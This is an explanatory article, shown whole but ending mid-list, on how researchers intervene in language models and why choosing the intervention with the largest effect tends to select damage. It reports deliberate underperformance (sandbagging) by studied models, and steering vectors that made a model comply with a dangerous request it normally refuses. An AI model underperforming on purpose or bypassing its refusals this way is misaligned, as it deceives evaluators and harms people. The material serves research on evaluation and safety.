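# When choosing interventions by effect size rewards breaking the model

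## Interventions and how their effects are measured

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model can get a perfect score for forgetting by answering questions with a single word repeated endlessly. Tests of forgetting are one example of a wider practice in which researchers change something about a neural network (a program that computes through layers of numbers, with settings that come from training), measure how much its behaviour shifts, and often keep the change that shifts it most. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, internal numbers or trained settings. Its effect size is how much the measured behaviour shifts when the researcher applies it.

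### From text to probabilities

A language model predicts text one piece at a time. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

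$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running vector after attention has made its addition. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and position. Activations change with every prompt. The weights, the numbers that training settled and that each layer multiplies by, stay the same from prompt to prompt.

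This additive design makes intervening easy. A researcher can subtract one part's contribution or add a new vector at a middle layer, and the later layers compute from the altered sum.

After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The score is a logit. A function named softmax then converts logits into probabilities: it raises the constant $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that

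$$p(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{\sum_y e^{z_y}},$$

with $z_A$ the logit of token $A$ and the sum running over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing. Only the differences between logits matter.

### What researchers change

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, or rotates them, to push the output toward a concept or behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested a common method, contrastive activation addition, in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The researcher runs the model on pairs of texts, one ending in an answer that shows the behaviour (honesty, for example) and the other in an answer that does not. The average difference between the two texts' activations at a chosen layer is the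 steering vector $s$. While the model generates, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength, and measures how much more the model favours answers that show the behaviour.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers measure the effect by how much worse the model then does at some task. They can replace the component's activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

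Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. It replaces an activation with the value it took on another input. To find where a model recalls the location of landmarks, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. The researcher then measures how far the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris. Because both prompts are in English and concern a landmark, the patch isolates the one thing that differs between them, which ablation cannot do. Copying activations from a good run into a run with a spoiled prompt tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. If an answer depends on two components both working, breaking either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it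 back.

A patch can copy the entire state at a site, or only part of it. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher measures how far each of the two activations extends along $v$ and changes only that amount:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v,$$

where $h_B$ is the activation in the run under study, $p_B$ its extent along $v$, and $p_A$ the extent in the other run. Somebody has to choose $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses by training: an optimizer adjusts the direction, or a larger subspace, until patching it produces the output that the researcher asked for. Whole-state patching involves no such search.

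Interventions on the input don't modify the network's internals. To make an optimized input, a researcher alters an image or text step by step to increase the response of a chosen neuron or output, then measures the effect by the size of that response. A jailbreak prompt uses wording that gets a forbidden request past the model's refusals. Researchers usually measure its effect by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that the grader is now often another language model.

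Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, aiming to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data (the forget set) without changing its behaviour on other data (the retain set). The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less probable. Researchers then measure how often the model still gives the old answers and how well it performs elsewhere. By a stricter standard, unlearning succeeds only if no one can distinguish the resulting model from one trained from scratch without the forget set. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that most current evaluations check only whether the model fails to answer and never make that comparison.

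### Effect size in logits

For experiments with two competing answers, the standard yardstick is the logit difference, $z_A - z_B$. It has a plain meaning. Dividing $p(A)$ by $p(B)$ cancels the long sum in the softmax formula and leaves

$$\ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = z_A - z_B,$$

so the logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of $A$ over $B$. Braun and colleagues define the effect size of steering as this difference with steering minus the difference without it.

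Suppose the log odds of answer $A$ over answer $B$ are $-1$ before an intervention and $+2$ after it. The effect is $2 - (-1) = 3$. $A$ goes from 0.37 times as probable as $B$ to 7.4 times as probable, an increase by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of $A$ would rise from 27% to 88%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a task in which the small language model GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The average logit difference there was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. An effect of 3 toward the wrong name would remove most of that difference.

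Published effects are usually averages over many prompts, which can hide cases where the intervention had the opposite of its intended effect. Braun and colleagues steered the chat model Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions. The average effect was positive for every method they tried for building the steering vector, but steering moved the model the wrong way on roughly a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual sets.

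Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but the contributions of a transformer's parts add up approximately in logits and not in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to one logit, which may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference. The choice of scale can therefore change which intervention scores highest, even when none of them damages the model.

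The logit difference also ignores every token other than the two it compares. Suppose only three tokens in the vocabulary matter: $A$ with logit 9, $B$ with logit 10 and an unrelated word with logit 8. One intervention raises $A$ to 12. The effect is 3, and the model now outputs $A$ about 87% of the time. Another intervention lowers $A$ to 1 and $B$ to $-1$. The effect is again 3, but the model now outputs the unrelated word more than 99% of the time and $A$ less than once in a thousand tries.

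The second model has suffered damage, meaning a loss of ability or fluency beyond the behaviour the researcher set out to change. Researchers must measure this separately. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) do so while training the intervention. Their objective rewards flipping the answer and penalises the distance between the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. It also penalises making changes in many places at once. These three goals conflict, and in their experiments interventions that flipped answers very effectively on the training prompts tended to disturb other tokens more on new prompts.

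### Controlling a model and explaining it

Some researchers intervene to control a model, such as by making it refuse dangerous requests or stop repeating a private fact. Others intervene to learn which parts of the model produce a behaviour when nobody interferes. One technique can serve both aims. Barez and colleagues describe steering as both a means of control and a causal test of what a direction in activation space represents. But evidence that an intervention controls a model may be far from enough to explain the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues write that the two aims "diverge". They found patches that made a model behave as if a feature of its input had changed, but worked through a route that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation.

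*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. If the researcher alters those activations and refusals increase, this shows that intervening at that layer has a causal effect on refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism by which the model refuses, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks.

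A causal finding of that sort may be enough for controlling a model, provided it holds up on the prompts the model will receive. An operator who wants fewer dangerous answers doesn't need to know why the vector works, but does need to know whether it damages the model, because the operator wants to keep using it. A vector that prevents dangerous answers by leaving the model unable to form a sentence makes it no safer than switching it off would.

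Using an intervention to explain how a model works unaided assumes that the model could have reached the altered state by itself, but often it could not. Activations or inputs outside the range that a model meets in normal use are off-distribution, and even a patch that copies only genuine values can produce them. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, all the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius $r$. A patched state takes its horizontal coordinate from a state at the disc's right edge and its vertical coordinate from a state at the top edge. It lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc, although both coordinates came from real states. They also found that in actual networks, patching along an average difference and patching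 with DAS both moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

An intervention can put a model in an unnatural state without misleading the researcher. Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless if it lies in a direction that has no effect on later layers, since the output is then the same as it would have been without it. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The model may then give exactly the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicted, but for an unrelated reason. Such a result still supports a claim about control, because the answer did change, but it doesn't support a claim about mechanism.

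Effective steering may depend little on the states a model reaches by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that, in both models tested, replacing the final token's state once with the exact state from the matching correct prompt produced less than 2% of the reference effect, which came from intervening at all layers. Some gap is expected because a single replacement is a smaller intervention, but one this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering simply puts the model into the state it would have reached on the correct prompt.

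It is less clear how often ordinary models reach a right answer by a wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, so that they would know which successful interventions depended on those pathways. They then looked for similar behaviour in models they had not altered. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task when they trained DAS but barred it from the directions that carried the genuine signal. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the check examines units one at a time and was unreliable on planted pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

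## Why selecting the largest effect tends to select damage

Damaging interventions can be rare among the changes a researcher could make but common among the changes a researcher keeps. If someone tries a thousand interventions and keeps the one with the largest effect, a damaging intervention will be kept whenever it ranks first, however rare that kind is. Damaging interventions tend to rank first when the score counts the absence of a behaviour, the search can reach interventions that damage the model, and the score doesn't penalise the damage.

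### What the argument needs

Many measures of success improve when a behaviour disappears. An unlearning score improves when the model stops giving correct answers, a jailbreak score may improve when it stops refusing, and an ablated component looks important when accuracy falls. A ruined model has none of these behaviours, so it can do well on all of these measures. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives an example using ROUGE, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. A model that refuses every question can bring ROUGE close to zero, while a model that had never seen the forget set might score higher because some of its reasonable answers would be partly right.

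The search must also be able to reach harmful interventions. A researcher who tries only tiny changes is unlikely to wreck the model, whatever the score rewards. But steering strength has no natural upper limit, and gradient ascent can keep lowering the probability of a text long after the model has stopped producing it. Training makes the search more efficient because an optimizer moves toward high scores rather than finding them by chance. For learned subspaces, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves to a first approximation that objectives rewarding a larger effect select inflated directions, which have a larger effect than copying the whole state.

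Finally, selecting the largest effect tends to favor damage only when the selection criterion doesn't penalize it. A researcher who tests only the target questions can't distinguish an intervention that removes one ability from one that removes all of them.

### An example with three interventions

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly, both on a target topic and on other topics. Random guessing would get 25% right. A researcher wants the model to fail only on the target topic and tries three interventions.

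| | Target questions (%) | Other questions (%) | Raw effect (points) | Effect minus drop on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 80 | | |
| A | 45 | 78 | 35 | 33 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 55 | 0 |

C has the largest raw effect, 55 points, although it reduces the model to chance on every topic. No intervention can score higher unless it pushes accuracy on the target topic below chance. A perfect intervention, which would leave the model at 25% on the target topic and 80% elsewhere, would also score 55 points, so the raw score can't rank it above C.

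Subtracting the drop in accuracy on the other questions ranks A first and C last. This correction assumes that general damage lowers accuracy equally on both sets of questions, so that the remaining drop is specific to the target. The ranking also depends on how much is subtracted. If the researcher subtracted only a tenth of the drop on the other questions, C would still rank first, with 49.5 points against 48 for B and 34.8 for A. Researchers can include such a penalty in a composite score, or set a limit on damage instead.

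### How much of the winning effect is targeted

Usually the pool of candidates is larger and the researcher sees only the total effect. A simple statistical model shows what to expect. Let the effect $E$ of each intervention be the sum of a targeted part $t$ and a part $d$ that comes from general damage, both measured relative to the average candidate. If $t$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_d$, then

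$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid E] = E \cdot \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_d^2}.$$

The left side is the average targeted part among interventions with effect $E$. The fraction on the right is the share of the total variance that comes from targeting. The standard deviations are squared, so a moderate difference in spread becomes a large difference in share. If $\sigma_t$ is 5 points and $\sigma_d$ is 15, the fraction is $25/250$, or one tenth. On average, 4 points of a 40-point effect would then come from targeting and 36 from damage.

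*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula for reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. In the derivation, the score is the sum of an answer's true quality and noise, and selecting high scores selects for both quality and noise, each in proportion to its variance. The paper also shows that the formula holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

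Searching more candidates raises the winning effect without changing the fraction of it that is targeted. In the example, the standard deviation of $E$ is $\sqrt{250}$, or about 15.8 points. The best of 10 normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore raises the winning effect from about 24 points to 51, the targeted part from 2.4 to 5.1, and the damage from 22 to 46.

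That may be a bad trade. Suppose a point of damage is $c$ times as bad as a point of targeted effect is good. The winner's expected value is then $0.1E - 0.9cE$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds one ninth. Beyond that point, the researcher would do better picking a candidate at random, and a wider search lowers the winner's expected value further.

An effect that comes from damage will replicate, unlike one that comes from ordinary measurement error. Measurement error can make an intervention look good when it does nothing. In an example from Smith and Winkler, reproduced in the online explainer *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The best-looking option will on average appear to be worth 0.85. A researcher can correct for such luck by measuring the winner again on fresh questions, but a model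 that can only guess will guess on those too.

### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The general problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, as in the formula above. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this. The problem is fairly mild when the error is normally distributed, because high scorers still do better on the goal, on average, than the rest.

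In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolating within the data and extrapolating beyond it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

Even the regressional form can become severe if damage has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. This is plausible for interventions if most changes to a network do little and a few destroy it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a score that equals the goal plus an independent error. With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls toward zero extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law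 and the goal has an upper limit, the correlation can become negative.

When errors follow a power law, the average amount by which extreme errors exceed a threshold grows in proportion to that threshold. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach the top group, so if it gets there, its score tends to be further above the cut-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even when score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive.

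*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the goal, the expected value of the goal falls back to its average before selection as the selection threshold rises without limit. If the error has light enough tails and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal instead grows indefinitely. Applied to interventions, the first result would mean that those with extreme effects are on average no better targeted than those chosen at random, and do a great deal of damage.

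Both results assume that error and goal are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post about the same mathematics, gives an example where this matters. Suppose the goal is normally distributed, and the error is normal for options of middling value and zero for all others. Hard selection then picks middling options with large errors, and the expected goal value no longer grows indefinitely. In this example, making the measure more accurate for the best options makes selection work worse, even without heavy tails.

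Interventions break the independence assumption because increasing their strength can increase both the targeted part of the effect and the damage. The targeted part is limited, since a model can't lose more than all of its accuracy on a topic, but the damage may keep growing. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compared methods of finding directions for steering and measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 multiplied the ratio of steered to normal perplexity by 1.6 for the gentlest method and by 4.34 for another. If strength isn't capped, a search for the largest effect can go past the range where more strength mostly produces more of the intended behaviour.

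A wider search can have the same result at no added strength. Gao and colleagues had a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated $n$ answers to each prompt and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As $n$ grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell, following the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

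where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. They fitted the curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers and then checked it on searches of up to 60,000. The formula for normal errors cannot produce the fall, because under it a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form.

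### When success requires a right answer

If damage scores well because the metric rewards the absence of a behavior, it should rarely get the highest score when the metric requires a correct answer that the model did not give before. Most possible answers to a question are wrong. A broken model that picks at random from 50,000 tokens will produce a particular one-token answer once in 50,000 tries on average.

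In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) ran a search that could easily have damaged the model. They made thousands of copies of a language model, added random noise to all of each copy's weights, scored each copy on a small set of problems, and let the best copies vote on new ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best 50 of 3,000 copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 86.7% accuracy. They newly solved 12.3% of the problems and gained credit for another 19.0%, which the original model had answered correctly but in a format that the strict checker rejected. Only 0.7% of the problems went from right to wrong.

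Selecting changes by correct answers therefore kept ones that helped, at least with a vote as a safeguard. But the changes that most improved one task tended to hurt others, and the score did not penalize this, so requiring correct answers protects the ability being tested but may leave other abilities unprotected.

The gains may be weak evidence about the weights themselves. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's output logits, using the same numbers throughout for each copy. On most reasoning tasks this did as well as changing the weights, or better. One of their results also shows that higher accuracy doesn't always mean a model is better at telling classes apart. On USPTO, a chemistry test in which the model classifies reactions, logit noise reached 42.7% accuracy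 against 39.4% for weight noise, but did so by predicting the most common class more often. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was lower, at 26.7% against 29.7%.

Random guessing can also make a damaged model look improved. If a researcher tests only four-choice questions that the model previously got wrong, a model that now guesses at random will answer about a quarter of them correctly and appear to have learned those answers.

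Noise can also bring out right answers that a model was suppressing. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) studied models that deliberately underperformed, and found that random weight noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. Removing the tendency to underperform was enough to produce right answers here, and crude noise could do that. But the method may not be dependable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that noise sometimes improved performance but did not distinguish deliberate underperformance from cases where researchers had failed to draw out a model's full ability.

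### Tests where any "yes" counts

A behaviour can be as easy to produce as to remove if a single word counts as showing it. Experiments that test whether language models can detect changes to their own activations have this weakness. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. In the best configuration, the model appeared to detect the injection 97.3% of the time.

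They then injected the same vectors and asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In that configuration, the injection moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no" toward "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Before the injection, the model preferred "no" by 3.96, so on average it still leaned toward "no" afterward. The 97.3% came from a score that subtracted this initial preference and counted movement toward "yes".

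Hahami and colleagues removed the problem by asking a different question. They injected the vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, so a general push toward "yes" was no help. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in an early layer.

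Other experiments found weaker biases toward "yes", or none. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injections into Claude Opus 4.1 did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. At very high strengths the model gave incoherent answers that were neither yes nor no, so that kind of damage would not have counted as detection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steering raised the share of "yes" answers to an absurd question about thoughts in a cow's mind from zero to a peak of 12–16%.

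Easy control questions can hide the general bias that a researcher needs to subtract from the measured effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often got wrong. The largest shift on questions about the injection itself was 39.1 points.

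### Whether a large effect is still evidence

A large effect rules out an intervention that does nothing, and under the normal model a larger effect always means a larger expected targeted part. But if that part is one tenth of the effect, increasing the effect from 20 points to 50 adds 3 points of expected targeting and 27 of damage. With heavy tails or a change of regime, the same increase may add no expected targeting.

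A large effect is evidence of targeting rather than damage only if targeted interventions produce such effects more often than damaging ones do. If 10% of targeted interventions and 40% of damaging ones reach 50 points, then observing an effect that large should cut the odds of targeting versus damage to a quarter of what they were. The researcher cannot learn those percentages from the effect alone.

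Measuring the damage $d$ directly makes the effect much more informative, because $t$ is then $E - d$ and each additional point of effect adds a full point to $t$. This is why A's 35 points are better evidence of targeting than C's 55, provided the other questions are broad enough to reveal any damage A has done.

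## Steering: stronger pushes and incoherent text

In steering, a single number, the strength $\alpha$, controls both the intended effect and much of the damage. With $v$ as the steering vector for a concept such as joy, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Steering a model towards joy at low strength changes its writing little. As the strength rises, the text becomes more joyful, then starts to repeat joyful words, and finally turns into gibberish. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives much of this sequence mathematically and compares it with the behaviour of eleven language models.

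### From a small push to a fixed output

Each later layer normalises its input, rescaling the vector to a standard length before using it, so the effect of the push depends on the length of $\alpha v$ relative to that of $h$. Suppose $h$ has length 100, $v$ has length 10, and the two are at right angles. At strength 1, the push turns the activation by about 6 degrees. At strength 10 it turns it by 45 degrees, and at strength 100 by about 84, which leaves little of the original direction.

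The later layers can't offset a large enough steering term $\alpha v$. Because they normalise their inputs, the vectors they add to the residual stream are bounded, while $\alpha v$ can grow without limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the researcher steers every token position, the output logits converge, as $\alpha$ grows, to values that depend only on $v$, so the prompt no longer affects the answer in the limit.

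To describe what happens at moderate strengths, they use a simplified model in which steering shifts each token's logit by a fixed amount per unit of strength. Call this amount $M(z)$ for token $z$. It is large for tokens that are much more common after texts that show the concept than after texts that don't. The steered probability is then

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}},$$

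where $p_0$ is the probability without steering. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the model's current average, with each token weighted by its probability. But steering raises that average, which overtakes one token after another until only those with the highest $M$ still gain.

Suppose the only possible tokens are "happy", "ecstatic" and "the", and each unit of a joy vector's strength adds 2 to the logit of "happy", 3 to the logit of "ecstatic" and nothing to the logit of "the".

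| Strength | "the" (%) | "happy" (%) | "ecstatic" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 34.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 63.3 | 34.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 96.8 |

At strength 8 the model would write little except "ecstatic". A score that counts joyful words would still rank strength 8 above strength 4, because their share rises from 97.9% to almost 100%.

Real models behaved similarly in most cases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked another language model whether sampled texts showed the concept. The share of texts showing it mostly rose with strength and then levelled off. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for "evil" included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous". Sometimes punctuation dominated instead, and the concept faded from the text.

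The damage grows at a different rate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which rises when a model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next in ordinary text. For small $\alpha$, they prove that in their simplified model the increase is approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V \alpha^2,$$

where $V$ is the average variance of $M$ across the model's next-token predictions. Doubling a weak push doubles the shift in logits but quadruples the damage. This favours gentle steering, since the first units of strength cost the least. The real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero on a million tokens of web text. At very high strengths the damage levelled off, because the output had already stopped depending on the prompt.

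### When a stronger push weakens the trait

A more demanding score can fall at high steering strengths. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, manipulation, unusual punctuation, and imitating a pirate or Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on expression of the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

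As steering strength increased, trait expression usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then declined. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths.

Choosing the strength with the highest trait score would therefore avoid the worst gibberish, but the chosen push would still tend to be too strong. Near the peak, the trait score barely changes with strength while coherence keeps falling, so a slightly weaker push would lose little of the trait and recover some coherence.

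Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a model was only instructed to adopt the trait. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two instructed models. These averages may exaggerate how much steering at a well-chosen strength reduces coherence and relevance, since the trials included pushes far beyond the peak.

Steering produced some kinds of behaviour better than others. For personality traits it scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored with an instruction. For imitating public figures it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 with an instruction. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

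The separation between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector did not predict how well the vector would work. Across the 50 behaviours, its correlation with trait expression was −0.045. However, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before text quality collapsed.

### Training a vector to have the largest effect

Some steering vectors come from a search for effect size alone. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a project that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner mentored, trains vectors without specifying any behaviour. The aim is to discover what a model might do that nobody has thought to ask for. The vector enters at an early layer, and an optimizer adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), Mack's follow-up, gives the simplest version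 as

$$\max_{\|u\|=1} \;\|\Delta(Ru)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1, $R$ is the length of the vector that the researcher adds, and $\Delta(Ru)$ is the resulting change at the later layer, averaged over prompts and token positions.

This objective doesn't measure the quality of the text. If $R$ were free, the optimizer could raise the score by making the vector longer. Fixing $R$ gives every candidate the same length, so a candidate can score higher only if the later layers respond more strongly to its direction. Mack argues that such directions are likely to matter to the network, because it damps most small disturbances. Random vectors of the same length usually did no more than rephrase the answer.

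The budget limits damage but doesn't rule it out. If $R$ is too small, even the best direction does nothing interesting, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most of the examples Mack tried, an intermediate value gave varied but fluent text.

At such values the method produced some coherent behaviours. Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Most of them only reworded the refusal, but two made the model actually comply, and two made it answer as if the request were about a fictional game. One of the game vectors also affected answers to unrelated questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in Minecraft. In a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%, a gain that damage to the model is very unlikely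 to produce.

These successes don't mean that the largest internal change reliably indicates useful behaviour. Most of the 32 vectors changed the text very little, even though the optimizer had trained each one to maximize its internal effect. Mack found the interesting ones by reading the model's output, so effect size was only the first stage of selection.

In the comments on Mack's post, one group reports that Llama 3.2 1B's output became highly repetitive once $R$ passed a threshold. They chose $R$ by how varied the outputs were, which worked fairly well because their measure treated repetitive texts as similar to one another. Another commenter considered training many vectors at once to make their effects as different from each other as possible. The commenter noted that a natural solution would be for every vector to produce gibberish, unless the model represents all gibberish alike,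 and suggested adding a term that rewards staying close to the unsteered activations.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* replaces trial and error with a procedure for setting the vector's length, $R$. When a vector is very short, the later activations change in proportion to its length. The procedure takes random directions and increases the length until the change departs from this proportional prediction by a preset amount. This is meant to find a length at which the network's response is no longer proportional but the vector does not yet overwhelm the network. The same preset amount worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters. Mack noticed no loss of fluency at the resulting lengths but did not measure it.

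### What steering costs other abilities

A steered model can lose knowledge or reasoning ability even when its text stays fluent. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested for this by steering two Llama models toward 14 styles, such as humorous, empathetic and concise, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which turns a plain-language request into adjustments to a model's features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. For comparison, Sprejer and colleagues put the same requests in the prompt.

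| | 8B, prompt | 8B, Auto Steer | 70B, prompt | 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested behaviour (out of 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers (%) | 66 | 46 | 87 | 73 |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour on both models, but it also badly degraded their answers. The lowest accuracy came from a request to be educational, which cut the 8B model's score to 24.7%, about what random guessing would get on four-choice questions. Some of the drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because answers in the wrong format were marked wrong, and these were often incoherent.

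The comparison also makes prompting look slightly better than it should. On the 70B model, the behaviour score was 3.09 without a request in the prompt and 3.11 with one, so prompting preserved accuracy there while barely changing the behaviour. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, to make a much broader comparison. They tested 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, varying the strength wherever a method allowed it. Nineteen methods act on activations. The other four are baselines, consisting of two ways of writing a prompt and two ways of training the model's weights. Most methods had to introduce 500 concepts into the model's answers.

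One metric, concept expression, measures the intended effect. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly the concept appears in it. Eleven metrics measure side effects:

- the fluency of the answer and its relevance to the instruction
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions
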